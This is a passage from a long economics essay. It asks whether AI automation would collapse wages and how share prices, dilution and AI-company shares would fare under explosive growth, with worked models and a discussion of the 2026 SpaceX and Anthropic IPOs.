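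Caplan does not dispute that wages would collapse. He thinks humans would do very well by owning the economy, even though they no longer contributed anything to it. But if he is right about growth, people with few assets have more to fear than Hanson suggests, because their capital would take much longer to make up for their lost pay.

### Weak links

Economists who study AI have lately made Caplan's objection more precise. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that depend on one another like links in a chain. They find that capital's productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's, so automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving humans to quickly improving machines. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two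 economists, this shift accounts for about half of past economic growth. The tasks that humans still do hold back the rest. If machines did nine-tenths of a job instantly and a person still had to do the last tenth, each person could finish at most ten times as many jobs. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up greatly only after machines take over the vast majority of these weak links.

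The resulting forecasts are far from Hanson's. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites Jones and Tonetti's figures of 4 per cent more output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites their fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by then, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes in its survey of this research that a growth model by Davidson and colleagues also allows an explosion despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

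Ems would be unusually good at removing weak links, because a copy of a person can do even the tenth of a job that is hard to automate, at least where that part doesn't need a body. So Jones and Tonetti's forecasts of slow change apply mainly to the years before machines can do everything, and they don't contradict what Hanson expects afterwards.

For a saver, the economy's growth rate matters as much as the fall in wages. Suppose a household gets 45,000 a year from work and 5,000 from capital. If it loses its wages entirely, its income from capital has to rise tenfold to replace them. The table shows how long that would take if capital income grew as fast as the economy.

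| Growth assumption | Output doubles in | Capital income rises tenfold in |
|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Em* | 1 month | Just over 3 months |
| Hanson's growth model, 45 per cent | 18 months | 5 years |
| Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, 13 per cent | Under 6 years | 19 years |
| Double Hanson's starting rate, 8.6 per cent | 8 years | 27 years |

In the first row, a household could get by on a small emergency fund. In the last row, someone who lost their job at 40 would need another source of money until they were 67, when their investments would replace their salary.

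### Would wages really collapse?

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a conclusion close to Hanson's without relying on brain emulation. It puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are personal guesses, but the paper explains the reasoning behind them. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and that amount falls when workers multiply faster than the capital they work with. AI workers could multiply that fast because they run on computers, and the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an immense task. In a Cobb-Douglas production function with exponents of 0.6 on labour and 0.4 on capital, a hundredfold increase in workers with no extra capital cuts wages by about 84 per cent.

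But AI workers would also build capital, such as railways. If capital grew a hundredfold too, wages in this example would return to where they started, because each worker would have as much equipment as before. Epoch AI's long-run argument therefore relies on inputs that nobody can make more of, such as land. If land has an exponent of 0.1, and capital's is lowered to 0.3 to make room for it, wages fall by 37 per cent when workers and capital both increase a hundredfold. For wages to fall by nine-tenths, workers and capital would have to increase ten-billionfold. A much smaller increase would be enough if other inputs could not easily replace land.

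Better technology raises wages, and Epoch AI thinks it could keep them up for many years. But progress can't continue for ever. At 1 per cent a year, productivity would grow by a factor of about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, a growing population of AI workers would again push wages down, as population growth did for most of history. Wages had a floor then, because people who couldn't feed themselves died and labour became scarcer. Machines that cost less to run than a human does would keep working for wages below that floor.

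*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) argues that economic theory alone can't settle whether full automation lowers wages. Trammell compares the arrival of robots to population growth. If people and equipment increase together and land is not scarce, there is no reason for wages to fall. The effect on wages then depends on how much a robot costs compared with the equipment that workers use. In a simple version of his model, where capital earns a third of income, wages stay at today's level if a robot costs twice as much as the equipment behind each worker. If robots cost more than that, wages rise first, because investors build more ordinary equipment before any robot pays for itself. For wages to fall by 90%, a robot would have to cost only 1/500 as much as the equipment behind each worker. The Epoch AI article's author replied that he and Trammell agreed almost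 exactly about the conditions for falling wages, and that he found those conditions fairly plausible.

The main disagreement is over returns to scale. Under constant returns, doubling every input doubles output. Hanson assumes diminishing returns, because without them the denominator of his growth formula would be zero and growth would accelerate forever. This assumption makes his growth forecast more cautious, but it also makes wages fall faster. In his model, wages halve whenever the price of machine workers halves, while in the simple version of Trammell's model they fall by about a fifth. Wages still keep falling in Trammell's model if robots keep getting cheaper relative to everything else, but savers would have three times as long to prepare.

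Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) describes an older proof that new technology raises average wages if capital goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods. Under competition and constant returns, the price of a product just covers what the firm pays for labour and machines. If machines get cheaper and investors want the same return as before, the saving goes to workers. In Hanson's model, the saving need not go to workers, because owners of land and other fixed resources can take part of the gain and the return on capital jumps.

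Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes constant returns. In his model, people end up earning the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Labour's share of income goes to zero as computing power grows, but total wages never fall below their level before AI. To prove that wages don't fall, he imagines a zone without AI where some workers produce as much as they used to. If they earned less than their old wage in the rest of the economy, moving them into the zone would raise total output. A competitive economy leaves no such gains unused, so they must earn at least their old wage. The argument fails, as Restrepo says, if the zone also needs land or energy that would have to be bid away from AI.

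Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less sure that workers would gain. Scarce materials such as rare earths could limit growth whatever AI can do. They also question Restrepo's starting point, an economy with no automation. Today's workers already benefit from a great deal of automation, and the proof doesn't rule out that automating the rest would make them worse off. Restrepo himself expects individual groups to suffer sudden losses if new abilities arrive while computing power is plentiful. A skill earns a premium while only humans have it, and that premium vanishes as soon as machines can do every task that requires it. The first em would be an extreme case, because it would arrive with all the skills of the person it was copied from.

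Two models from 2026 predict that more automation will raise average pay, but both concern machines that only partly replace workers. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), wages are highest at a certain labour share of income. The American share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019 but is still above that level in the model, so a further fall would raise wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI lowers labour's share once it can replace workers fairly easily, and that a separate threshold determines its effect on the wage. At the model's baseline settings, more AI lowers the share but raises the wage. Ems would be nearly perfect substitutes for people, which puts them well outside the range in which these models predict higher wages.

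Epoch AI accepts that everyone would still find work because everyone has a comparative advantage in something, but points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine what that work pays. Suppose an em can draft a contract for $5 in total costs and a human needs ten hours to do the same. The human can always get the job by charging slightly less than $5, or about 50 cents an hour.

In Hanson's own model, human wages can survive because some customers may insist on being served by a real human, for status or other reasons. If such jobs keep 5 per cent of output, compared with labour's original 25 per cent, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages grow with it. If labour's share fell to 5 per cent overnight, average pay would drop by four-fifths, then take about five and a half years to return to its old level and begin to exceed it.

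Forethought gives the example of a concert, which audiences value partly because people perform it. Thompson and colleagues mention sport, which would lose much of its point without human athletes. Restrepo is more doubtful about care work. He asks whether anybody would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless team of superhuman experts who knew them perfectly. Demand for human work would also have to keep pace with an economy growing by about 31 per cent a year. Ems on subsistence wages would have little to spend on concerts, so most customers would be humans who owned capital. Even human performers who owned no capital would then depend on those owners keeping their wealth.

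## Whether shares as a whole would gain from very fast growth

In Hanson's growth model, the return on capital jumps to about 47 per cent, and owners of capital get rich by earning that return on whatever they hold after the jump. Someone who buys shares today also depends on share prices, which could fall when investors realise that fast growth is coming.

The share that pays 4 a year was worth 80, or about 426 if its dividend jumped to 40 after 15 years and r stayed the same. But suppose everybody's spending also rises tenfold in year 15. Extra money will then matter less to people than it does today, so they will pay less now for dividends that arrive after the rise. With logarithmic utility (σ = 1), each unit of money is then worth a tenth as much to them, so a dividend of 40 counts the same as 4 does now, and the share is still worth 80. With σ = 2, each unit is worth a hundredth as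 much, and the share is worth about 45, little more than the present value of its first 15 dividends. With σ = 0.5, the share is worth about 163.

A worker who had lost their wages by year 15 would need the dividends much more than these prices imply. That is a good reason for the worker to own shares, but it has little effect on the market price if such workers own only a small part of the market.

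### Two opposing effects of growth

Steady growth works in the same way. The best plan for saving still makes the last unit equally valuable now and in year t. For any σ, one more unit is worth c^(−σ) to someone who already spends c, so

c₀^(−σ) = e^((r−ρ)t) × cₜ^(−σ)

where ρ is their impatience. If spending grows at the rate g, then cₜ = c₀e^(gt), and the two sides are equal only when

r = ρ + σg

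People who expect to be much richer want to borrow and spend some of that future wealth now. They can't all do it, because next year's output doesn't exist yet, so the interest rate rises until they no longer want to.

Now take a share in the whole economy, with a dividend D that also grows at the rate g. The present value of later dividends shrinks at the rate r − g, and all of them together are worth D/(r − g). Substituting for r gives the price-dividend ratio, which is the share's price divided by its yearly dividend:

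P/D = 1/(ρ + (σ − 1)g)

Faster growth raises future dividends, which pushes share prices up, but it also raises the interest rate used to discount those dividends, which pushes prices down. The interest rate has the larger effect if σ is above 1. The table assumes ρ is 2 per cent.

| σ | Growth rises from | Interest rate rises from | Price-dividend ratio goes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% to 10% | 6% to 22% | 25 to 8.3 |
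| 1 | 2% to 10% | 4% to 12% | 50 to 50 |
| 0.5 | 2% to 3% | 3% to 3.5% | 100 to 200 |

When σ is 0.5, one extra percentage point of growth doubles the price. The formula gives an infinite price at 4 per cent growth, so the last row stops at 3 per cent.

The growth theorist Paul Romer (2002), in *The Effect of Changes in Economic Growth on Stock Prices*, used a thought experiment to argue that interest rates have to respond to faster growth. In it, aliens give us technology that improves so fast that growth rates shoot up. If the interest rate r stayed the same while the growth rate g rose to meet it, one share of Coca-Cola would be worth a trillion trillion dollars. Nobody would pay that, so r must rise too.

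Romer thinks people go wrong because they reason from single firms. If one firm's profits start growing at 3 per cent a year while the interest rate stays at 7 per cent, its share price rises from about 14 times its yearly payout to 25 times. Investors often see this with young companies. One firm's success doesn't change the interest rate, because it doesn't make the whole population richer. If every firm starts growing faster at once, the population does get richer and the interest rate changes.

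### After the fall

With σ = 2, shares lose two-thirds of their market value when the news arrives. Dividends then grow at 10 per cent a year instead of 2, and the share price grows at the same rate. The price takes 11 years to return to its level before the news. It takes about 14 years to overtake the path it would have followed without the news, because it starts at a third of that path and grows 8 percentage points a year faster (ln 3 / 0.08 = 13.7). A shareholder who reinvests every dividend takes about 7 years to become as wealthy as they would have been without the news, because their annual return has risen from 6 to 22 per cent.

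So whether the holder is better off depends on when they need the money. A person who lives on the dividends and never sells is better off from the first year. Someone who loses their job in year 3 and must sell shares to pay the rent would have been better off if the growth had never come. A person who kept their savings in short-term deposits until the day after the news could then buy three times as many shares as they could have the day before. In this case, the 2007 commenter's advice to buy shares early and hold them through the boom is worse than waiting, though waiting requires the saver to notice the news no later than everyone else and still have savings to invest.

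The fall could also come long before the faster growth. If investors learn today that growth will rise to 10 per cent in 15 years, the ratio immediately drops from 25 to about 16, then drifts down to 8.3 by the time the faster growth starts.

### Orchards and machines

The formula comes from a model by the economist Robert Lucas. *The Lucas Asset Pricing Model* (Carroll, 2023) describes an economy of identical people who own identical fruit trees. The fruit rots if nobody eats it, and nobody can plant another tree. Total spending therefore equals total dividends, and a better harvest next year means people will be less hungry then. With logarithmic utility, the price of a tree depends only on this year's fruit, however large later harvests are.

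The calculations above also assume that growth changes once and stays at its new rate for ever, that nobody is uncertain about it, and that owners keep their trees. Adding uncertainty makes only a moderate difference. If dividends also fluctuate by about 10 per cent a year, the ratios for σ = 2 become roughly 33 and 9 instead of 25 and 8.3.

The assumption that nobody can plant trees matters much more. Firms mostly own things that other people can make, such as buildings and computers, and Carroll notes that a constant price of capital is more plausible for machines than for trees. Romer's main calculation uses an economy of this kind, in which people always invest the same fraction s of output and a fraction α of output goes to profits. In the long run, the interest rate is α/s times the growth rate g. If α is 30 per cent and s is 15 per cent, the interest rate is always twice the growth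 rate, and the ratio of share prices to earnings is 0.5/g, which is 25 when growth is 2 per cent and 5 when it is 10 per cent.

This looks like the orchard with σ = 2, but shareholders fare quite differently. In Romer's economy, the total value of all firms equals the cost of their capital. News of faster growth doesn't change how many machines there are, so prices need not crash. The ratio falls because each machine gradually earns more. Existing shareholders do well, but anybody who buys a new machine for the same price does equally well, so buying early brings no special reward.

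The assumption that everyone is identical is also doubtful, since AI would affect owners and workers very differently. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model without this assumption, by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, yet the interest rate on safe lending falls to nearly zero, so r = ρ + σg fails for safe loans. The lower safe rate doesn't help share prices, though, because the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 per cent. The rate that discounts dividends is therefore still about as high as in the top row of the table.

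### Could the effect go either way?

In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use the discounting argument to reject the popular idea that technology companies' share prices show when investors expect advanced AI. They give four reasons why share prices might not rise even if investors were sure it was coming. They wanted to know what investors believe, but their reasons matter just as much to a saver who is right about AI and hopes to profit.

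They consider it most important that shares are worth nothing if AI kills everyone. Even a small chance of this has a large effect on prices. If h, the yearly chance that money stops mattering, is 1 per cent, the discount rate rises by one percentage point and the ratio for σ = 1 drops from 50 to 33.

AI companies might also not keep their profits. They may have promised to give them away, as OpenAI had when it capped investors' returns, or a government might take over the firm.

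The profits might also go to a firm whose shares the public can't buy. OpenAI was private when Chow and colleagues wrote, and a commenter, Ben West, suggested that Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment in it could give ordinary shareholders a share of its profits. West estimated that the deal might add 60 per cent to Microsoft's value, but Halperin pointed out that he had treated a capped total as a yearly payment. Microsoft's shares rose about 1 per cent when it confirmed the investment, though investors had probably expected the deal.

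Their last reason is the discount rate. They define transformative AI that goes well as AI that raises world growth above 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent growth, the price-dividend ratio for σ = 2 would fall from 25 to about 3, and the share price would take more than seven years to overtake its old path. For σ = 1, the ratio would stay at 50.

Chow and colleagues use the inverse of σ, the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, and state the condition the wrong way round. Growth lowers share prices when this elasticity is below 1, not above it. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they correctly say that prices would fall steeply if the elasticity were 0.1, a figure estimated from people's mortgage choices. But that would make σ equal to 10, which is hard to believe here because the formula would then require a real interest rate of 22 per cent in an economy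 growing at 2 per cent.

So the answer depends on whether σ is above or below 1, and economists don't agree. Romer says that most measurements put it above 1. According to Chow and colleagues, economists who study the wider economy usually assume the same, while those who study asset prices usually assume the opposite. Chow and colleagues compare interest rates with growth forecasts and get values of 0.63 and 0.82 in the versions they find most informative. At these values, growth would raise share prices. But the forecasts explain only a small part of movements in interest rates, so I would not put much weight on these values.

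Matthew Barnett, whose earlier remarks on chip makers the post had cited, replied in the comments in October 2023. He weakly agreed with nearly all the arguments but thought the conclusion went too far. He thought it made more sense to ask which shares would do better than others than whether shares in general would rise. Chip makers are mostly public companies, are hard for new competitors to displace, and have tended to gain when people expect more demand for hardware. He noted that Nvidia's shares had risen about 161 per cent in less than a year.

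Nvidia's rise fits Romer's account of a single firm. Investors expected much higher profits from one company while the economy grew at its usual pace, which would not make the interest rate jump. In a real growth explosion, chip makers' shares could beat the market and still lose value. If the market fell by two-thirds, a chip maker's shares would have to triple relative to the market to keep their value.

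### New firms and new shares

Holders of existing shares also miss part of the growth, because some of it goes to firms that don't exist yet. Suppose all listed firms together earn 100, and ten years later total profits have doubled to 200. Firms founded in the meantime earn 60 of this, which leaves 140 for the old firms. If the old firms have also issued 20 per cent more shares, to pay for expansion and reward their managers, their profit per share has risen by only about a sixth.

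This is called dilution. It need not be unfair, since people who buy new shares at a proper price bring in money that the firm can invest. But the growth this money produces belongs to the new shareholders. Founders and early backers also keep much of the gain from a successful new firm, because the public can buy shares only once the firm is listed, at the price it has reached by then. An index fund has the same problem, because it must find the money to buy newly listed firms at that price.

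Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, estimate that dilution reduces growth for existing shareholders by about 2 percentage points a year. They compared the total value of the American stock market with an index of share prices. Between 1926 and 2001, total value grew 5.49 times as much as prices did, which implies there were about five and a half shares in 2001 for each one in 1926.

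Bernstein and Arnott found the same pattern abroad. In seven countries that escaped serious war damage in the twentieth century, output grew by an average of 3.0 per cent a year and dividends per share by 0.7 per cent. In nine countries devastated by war, output grew by 2.7 per cent a year, but dividends per share shrank by 1.4 per cent. The devastated countries rebuilt quickly, but they needed a great deal of new capital, and the growth went to the investors who supplied it. Bernstein and Arnott suspect that very rapid technical change would, like war, hurt shareholders by making existing factories worthless.

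Buybacks can outweigh dilution. According to MSCI's *Every Share Counts*, American companies have more recently bought back more shares than they issued, while dilution has persisted in China, Saudi Arabia and other emerging markets. But buybacks would probably not continue in a growth explosion. An economy that doubles every 18 months, as in Hanson's model, has to build machines very quickly, and firms would need their cash for that.

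The price formula can take account of dilution. If only a fraction φ of the economy's growth reaches the dividends of existing shares, the price-dividend ratio becomes

P/D = 1/(ρ + (σ − φ)g)

Faster growth now raises the price only if σ is below φ, rather than below 1. With σ = 1 and half the growth going to newcomers, the ratio falls from 33 to 14 when growth rises from 2 to 10 per cent. In Bernstein and Arnott's seven peaceful countries, dividends per share grew about two-fifths as fast as output per person. If φ stayed that low, faster growth would lower share prices even at the values of σ that Chow and colleagues estimated.

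### What happened when economies grew quickly

Shareholders have not earned higher returns in countries that grew faster. Ritter (2005), in *Economic growth and equity returns*, found a negative correlation between real share returns and growth in output per person from 1900 to 2002. Marginal Revolution's *Growth and Stocks Seem Unrelated* (2005) puts it at −0.37 and reports correlations near zero for two other groups of countries over shorter periods. Hsu, Ritter and colleagues (2022), in *What Matters More for Emerging Markets Investors*, extended the data to 2019 and found correlations of −0.31 for 21 developed countries and 0.19 for 15 emerging ones. None of these correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero.

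China's output per person grew by 8.4 per cent a year from 2000 to 2019, and its shares returned 5.5 per cent after inflation. Mexico's output per person grew by only 1.2 per cent a year from 1996 to 2019, yet its shares returned 5.8 per cent. Dilution can't explain China's result, since earnings per share grew almost as fast as the economy. Investors must have paid more for each unit of earnings at the start of the period than at the end.

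Ritter concludes that a fast-growing country is a good investment only if its shares are cheap. American shares are not cheap now. According to *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), the price-dividend ratio of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is historically high.

These comparisons can't properly test the interest-rate effect, because investors can move money between countries, and so a boom in one country changes the world's interest rate only slightly. Over shorter periods, growth looks much better for shareholders. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, find that real returns on shares tend to be higher when economic growth is higher and inflation is lower. But that pattern mostly reflects booms and recessions rather than permanent changes in the growth rate.

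Earlier technological revolutions were slow by the standards of Hanson's model. Bernstein and Arnott believe that technology changed everyday life more between 1820 and 1855, when railways and the telegraph arrived, than in any other period in history. The American economy grew sixfold in those 35 years, or about 5 per cent a year.

Even so, shareholders did well in the century after 1900. American shares have returned 6.6 per cent a year after inflation since then, according to Dimson and colleagues, which is about twice the growth rate of the economy. Most of this return came from the dividends themselves, as dividends per share hardly grew in the twentieth century. Shareholders' wealth grew faster than the economy if they reinvested their dividends, but fell steadily behind it if they spent them.

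Owners of older technologies sometimes did better than owners of new ones. Railways made up 63 per cent of the American stock market in 1900 and make up less than 1 per cent today, yet Dimson and colleagues find that railway shares have beaten both the market and their newer competitors. An industry can shrink to a tiny fraction of the market and still reward its owners if it pays them well while other industries issue many new shares. About 70 per cent of today's American companies are in industries that were small or absent in 1900, so someone who bought the whole market that year and never bought more shares would have missed most of them.

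More recent technology shares have also done well, returning 14.1 per cent a year over 29 years against 10.0 per cent for the American market, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn't equate with bubbles* (2026). At those rates, a dollar grew to about 46 dollars in technology and about 16 in the market. Even people who bought technology shares at the peak in March 2000, in what Romer considers a bubble, have since beaten the market.

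New technology has seldom made shareholders as a whole much richer than they would otherwise have been. Hsu and colleagues explain that competition forces firms to pass the gains on through higher wages and lower prices. Ritter adds that technical change raises profits only where firms have lasting monopolies. If machines replaced workers, the gains that used to go into wages could go to owners instead, which might help shareholders more than growth does.

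Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. From 1989 to 2017, the value of American companies per person rose by 7.2 per cent a year after inflation. *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) attributes 40 per cent of that rise to a shift of income towards shareholders, mainly at workers' expense, and only 25 per cent to economic growth. From 1952 to 1988, growth explained all of the increase in share values, but the increase was only a third as large.

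That shift has a limit, because owners can take over the workers' share of income only once. If capital's share rises from 40 per cent of income to all of it, capital's income grows by a factor of 2.5, on top of any gain from economic growth. In the orchard with σ = 2, a rise in growth to 10 per cent cuts the price-dividend ratio to a third of its previous level. If both changes happened on the same day, a shareholder would still be about 17 per cent poorer.

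## Which assets would gain most if machines replace labour

News of faster growth can lower share prices, because investors who expect to be richer care less about extra money. Workers who expect to lose their wages, by contrast, should be willing to pay a lot today for anything that pays out when machines take their jobs. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, argues that this explains part of the high price of AI companies' shares, which people may be buying as insurance against AI.

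### AI shares as insurance

Chen's model has a typical household, which trades shares on the stock market, and AI owners, whose private stakes the household can't buy. In an ordinary year, everyone's consumption grows by 2 per cent. Each year there is also a chance p of a "singularity", which here means a sudden jump in what AI can produce. If one happens, total consumption rises by half but the household's share of it halves, so the household's consumption falls by a quarter.

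AI shares pay 15 per cent of all dividends before the singularity and 32 per cent afterwards. Total dividends also rise by half, so AI shares pay 3.2 times as much as before and other shares pay 1.2 times as much. Chen sets risk aversion, σ, at 4, so an extra unit of money is worth about 3.16 times as much to the household after its loss as before (0.75^(−4)).

The price-dividend ratio of either kind of share is

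P/D = A/(1 − A), with A = β(1 + g)^(1−σ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − x) × m^(−σ) × G]

Here β = 0.96 is the weight the household gives to next year's satisfaction compared with this year's, and g = 2 per cent is the normal growth rate. The chance that a singularity kills everyone is x, the household keeps a fraction m = 0.75 of its consumption if people survive, and G is the factor by which the share's dividend jumps.

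A is today's value of next year's dividend, per unit of this year's dividend. The first term in the brackets covers ordinary years, and the second covers singularities that people survive. Extinction adds nothing because nobody is left to spend the dividend. A dividend two years away is worth A², one three years away is worth A³, and the series adds up to A/(1 − A).

Suppose p is 0.5 per cent and there is no risk of extinction. For other shares, the expression in brackets equals 0.995 + 0.005 × 3.16 × 1.2 = 1.014. Multiplying by 0.96 × 1.02^(−3) gives an A of 0.917 and a ratio of about 11.1. For AI shares, the formula gives 17.5. But it assumes that their dividends more than triple at every later singularity, which can't happen once those dividends make up a third of the total. Chen's exact calculation, which corrects for this, gives 15.5.

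Without any chance of a singularity, both ratios would be 9.5, so the threat of displacement makes all shares more valuable. Other shares gain a little because their dividends also rise when the household gets poorer. If the household kept its share of consumption and became 50% richer, the ratios would be about 9.1 for other shares and 9.3 for AI shares, both lower than without a singularity. If its consumption stayed the same, they would be 9.6 and 10.6. Most of the premium on AI shares therefore depends on the household becoming poorer.

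The premium on AI shares grows with the danger. At p = 1 per cent, Chen gets 26.5 for AI shares and 13.3 for others, a ratio of about two to one. Extinction risk reduces the premium, because insurance is useless to investors who don't survive. If a fifth of singularities killed everyone, the figures would be 20.5 and 12.0.

A high price also means a low return in normal times. The table shows the model's yearly returns at p = 0.5 per cent.

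| Holding | Year without a singularity | Year with one |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 8.6% | 198% |
| Other shares | 11.2% | 33% |
| Both, in proportion to market value | 10.7% | 66% |

Averaged over years with and without a singularity, AI shares return 9.5 per cent and other shares 11.3 per cent. There is an 86 per cent chance that 30 years pass without a singularity, in which case someone who held AI shares throughout would have about half as much as someone who held the others. So the asset that gains most when machines replace labour can still be a poor investment on average. It suits people who would lose more from a singularity than the typical household would, or who think one is likelier than other investors do. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent a year when other investors put it at 0.5 per cent would value AI shares at 26.5 times their dividends and could buy them for 15.5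 times.

### How far to trust the model

Chen chose the model's numbers to illustrate the idea and did not estimate them from data. With these numbers, ordinary shares pay annual dividends of about 9 per cent of their price, several times what American shares actually pay. As evidence for the idea, Chen cites the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, which has risen about 50 per cent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but concedes that faster-growing profits explain part of the difference and that the S&P 500 also contains plenty of AI firms.

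AI agents produced most of *Hedging the Singularity* from a short outline by Chen, who wrote the preface and corrected some errors by hand. Automated tests caught made-up data in the opening figure of early drafts. Chen also notes in the preface that Proposition 3 is incorrect as written and holds only if one leaves out the risk of extinction. Under this proposition, a sufficiently cautious household would block AI development, even if doing so meant some loss and even if AI were more likely to help than harm it, because the household can't insure against the harm. The share prices don't depend on Proposition 3, and readers can check the 11.1 with a calculator.

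A more serious weakness is the assumption that the profits will go to listed AI firms. If those firms still paid 15 per cent of all dividends because the gains went to private firms, AI shares and other shares would both trade at 11.7 times dividends, and AI shares would offer no special protection. The model also fixes the household's loss in advance, however many AI shares the household owns, so it can't show how many to buy.

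People who expect government help have less reason to pay extra for AI shares as insurance. Chen considers a much bigger singularity, in which total consumption rises tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth, so that its consumption halves. The household would then value extra money so highly that the formula gives no finite price for either kind of share. But a transfer funded by a 30 per cent tax on the AI owners could raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the proceeds.

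### The missing part of the hedge

The typical household can't insure itself fully because much of the future profit from AI will go to founders, backers of private firms and firms that don't exist yet. If someone starts the leading robot maker in 2035, no one can buy a share of its profits today. Chen takes the point about future firms from a 2012 model by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, in which innovators displace the owners of older firms.

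If households could buy all these stakes, their investment gains from a singularity would make up for their lost wages, and most of the premium on listed AI shares would disappear.

Even the listed part is expensive for a family with few savings. Suppose a household spends 50,000 a year and a singularity would cut this to 37,500. Each 1,000 of annual dividends from AI shares would grow by 2,200 in the singularity. To make up the 12,500 difference from dividends alone, the household would need AI shares that now pay about 5,700 a year. At 15.5 times dividends, those shares would cost about 88,000, more than twice what the 30-year-old in the earlier example has in shares.

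### What the public could buy by December 2026

In December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in Elon Musk's AI company xAI, but Americans couldn't do so through their retirement accounts. They expected more of the returns from AI to go to private investors. Their example soon went out of date, because xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026 and SpaceX first sold shares to the public that June, in an initial public offering (IPO).

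SpaceX reserved at least a fifth of its $75 billion offering for ordinary investors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Small investors have powered SpaceX higher* (2026), and the broker Fidelity let in customers with as little as $2,000 in their accounts. But Musk has 85.1 per cent of the votes. Shareholders also have to take securities claims to arbitration, and need tens of billions of dollars' worth of stock to sue on the company's behalf, according to the National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026). Musk could receive up to 1.3 billion more shares, roughly a tenth of the number that existed at the IPO, which would dilute other shareholders' stakes. A billion of those shares depend on a Martian colony with a million inhabitants.

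Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, followed on 19 November. It set aside up to 20 per cent of the offered shares for ordinary investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. That is about 1 per cent of the company. Orders were nearly seven times the supply, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that existing backers got priority. Everyone else had to buy on the open market. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, so those who bought at the opening price were down 13 per cent by the close.

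Earlier investors had paid an average of $11.50 a share, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic closes first day at $97.17 after record $1.5 trillion IPO*, so their money had grown about sevenfold before the public could buy at $83. The same report notes that each of the 12 biggest American IPOs since 2008 fell below its first trading price within a year. People who missed the offering may therefore be able to buy for less later, unless the event they want to insure against comes first.

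Anthropic's public shareholders get a claim on profits but almost no power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company owned by the seven founders holds one special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote, and a separate trust elects most of the directors. Weak voting rights haven't hurt investors in the past. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology firms that listed with unequal votes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years. This may be because only the most promising firms can get investors to accept such terms.

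For someone buying the shares as insurance, the company's legal duties may matter more than the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity. If AI displaced most workers, the directors might have good grounds under these rules to give up some profit. That might benefit society, but the shares would pay less when their owners most needed the money.

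OpenAI remains private. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, reports that Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 because of the company's safety work. For now, the public can own part of OpenAI mainly through Microsoft's shares. Alphabet, which owns Google's AI business, has been listed for two decades, but its shareholders also own a huge advertising business.

Large listed companies also own much of Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) puts Alphabet's stake at nearly 10 per cent and Amazon's at close to 11 per cent, worth about $149 billion and $159 billion at the IPO price. Each stake is more than 4 per cent of its owner's market value. At first, investors in an S&P 500 fund owned part of Anthropic through the fund only because it held shares in companies with such stakes. Anthropic itself had not joined the index when Gulf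 News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* appeared.

### What would still be scarce

AI firms are only one possible hedge. An asset can earn far more after labour becomes cheap if it is hard to make more of it. In an economy that produces 100, for example, workers might receive 60, owners of machines 35 and landowners 5. If machines then take over all the work, output rises to 1,000 and landowners still receive 5 per cent, each hectare earns ten times as much as before. Machine owners receive the other 950, but if there are now 30 times as many machines, each one earns slightly less than it used to, so an investor who never bought more machines has gained nothing.

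Demand matters as well. If land's part of income fell from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, rents would not rise at all.

Economists disagree about what people would want more of if machines replaced labour. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where part of the value comes from the human who provides the service. He described some evidence from an experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast. People would pay much more for a one-off art print by a person than for one by an AI. They would pay much less for the human print if there were 500 copies, but the number of copies didn't affect what they would pay for the AI print. They seemed to be paying for a connection with the artist.

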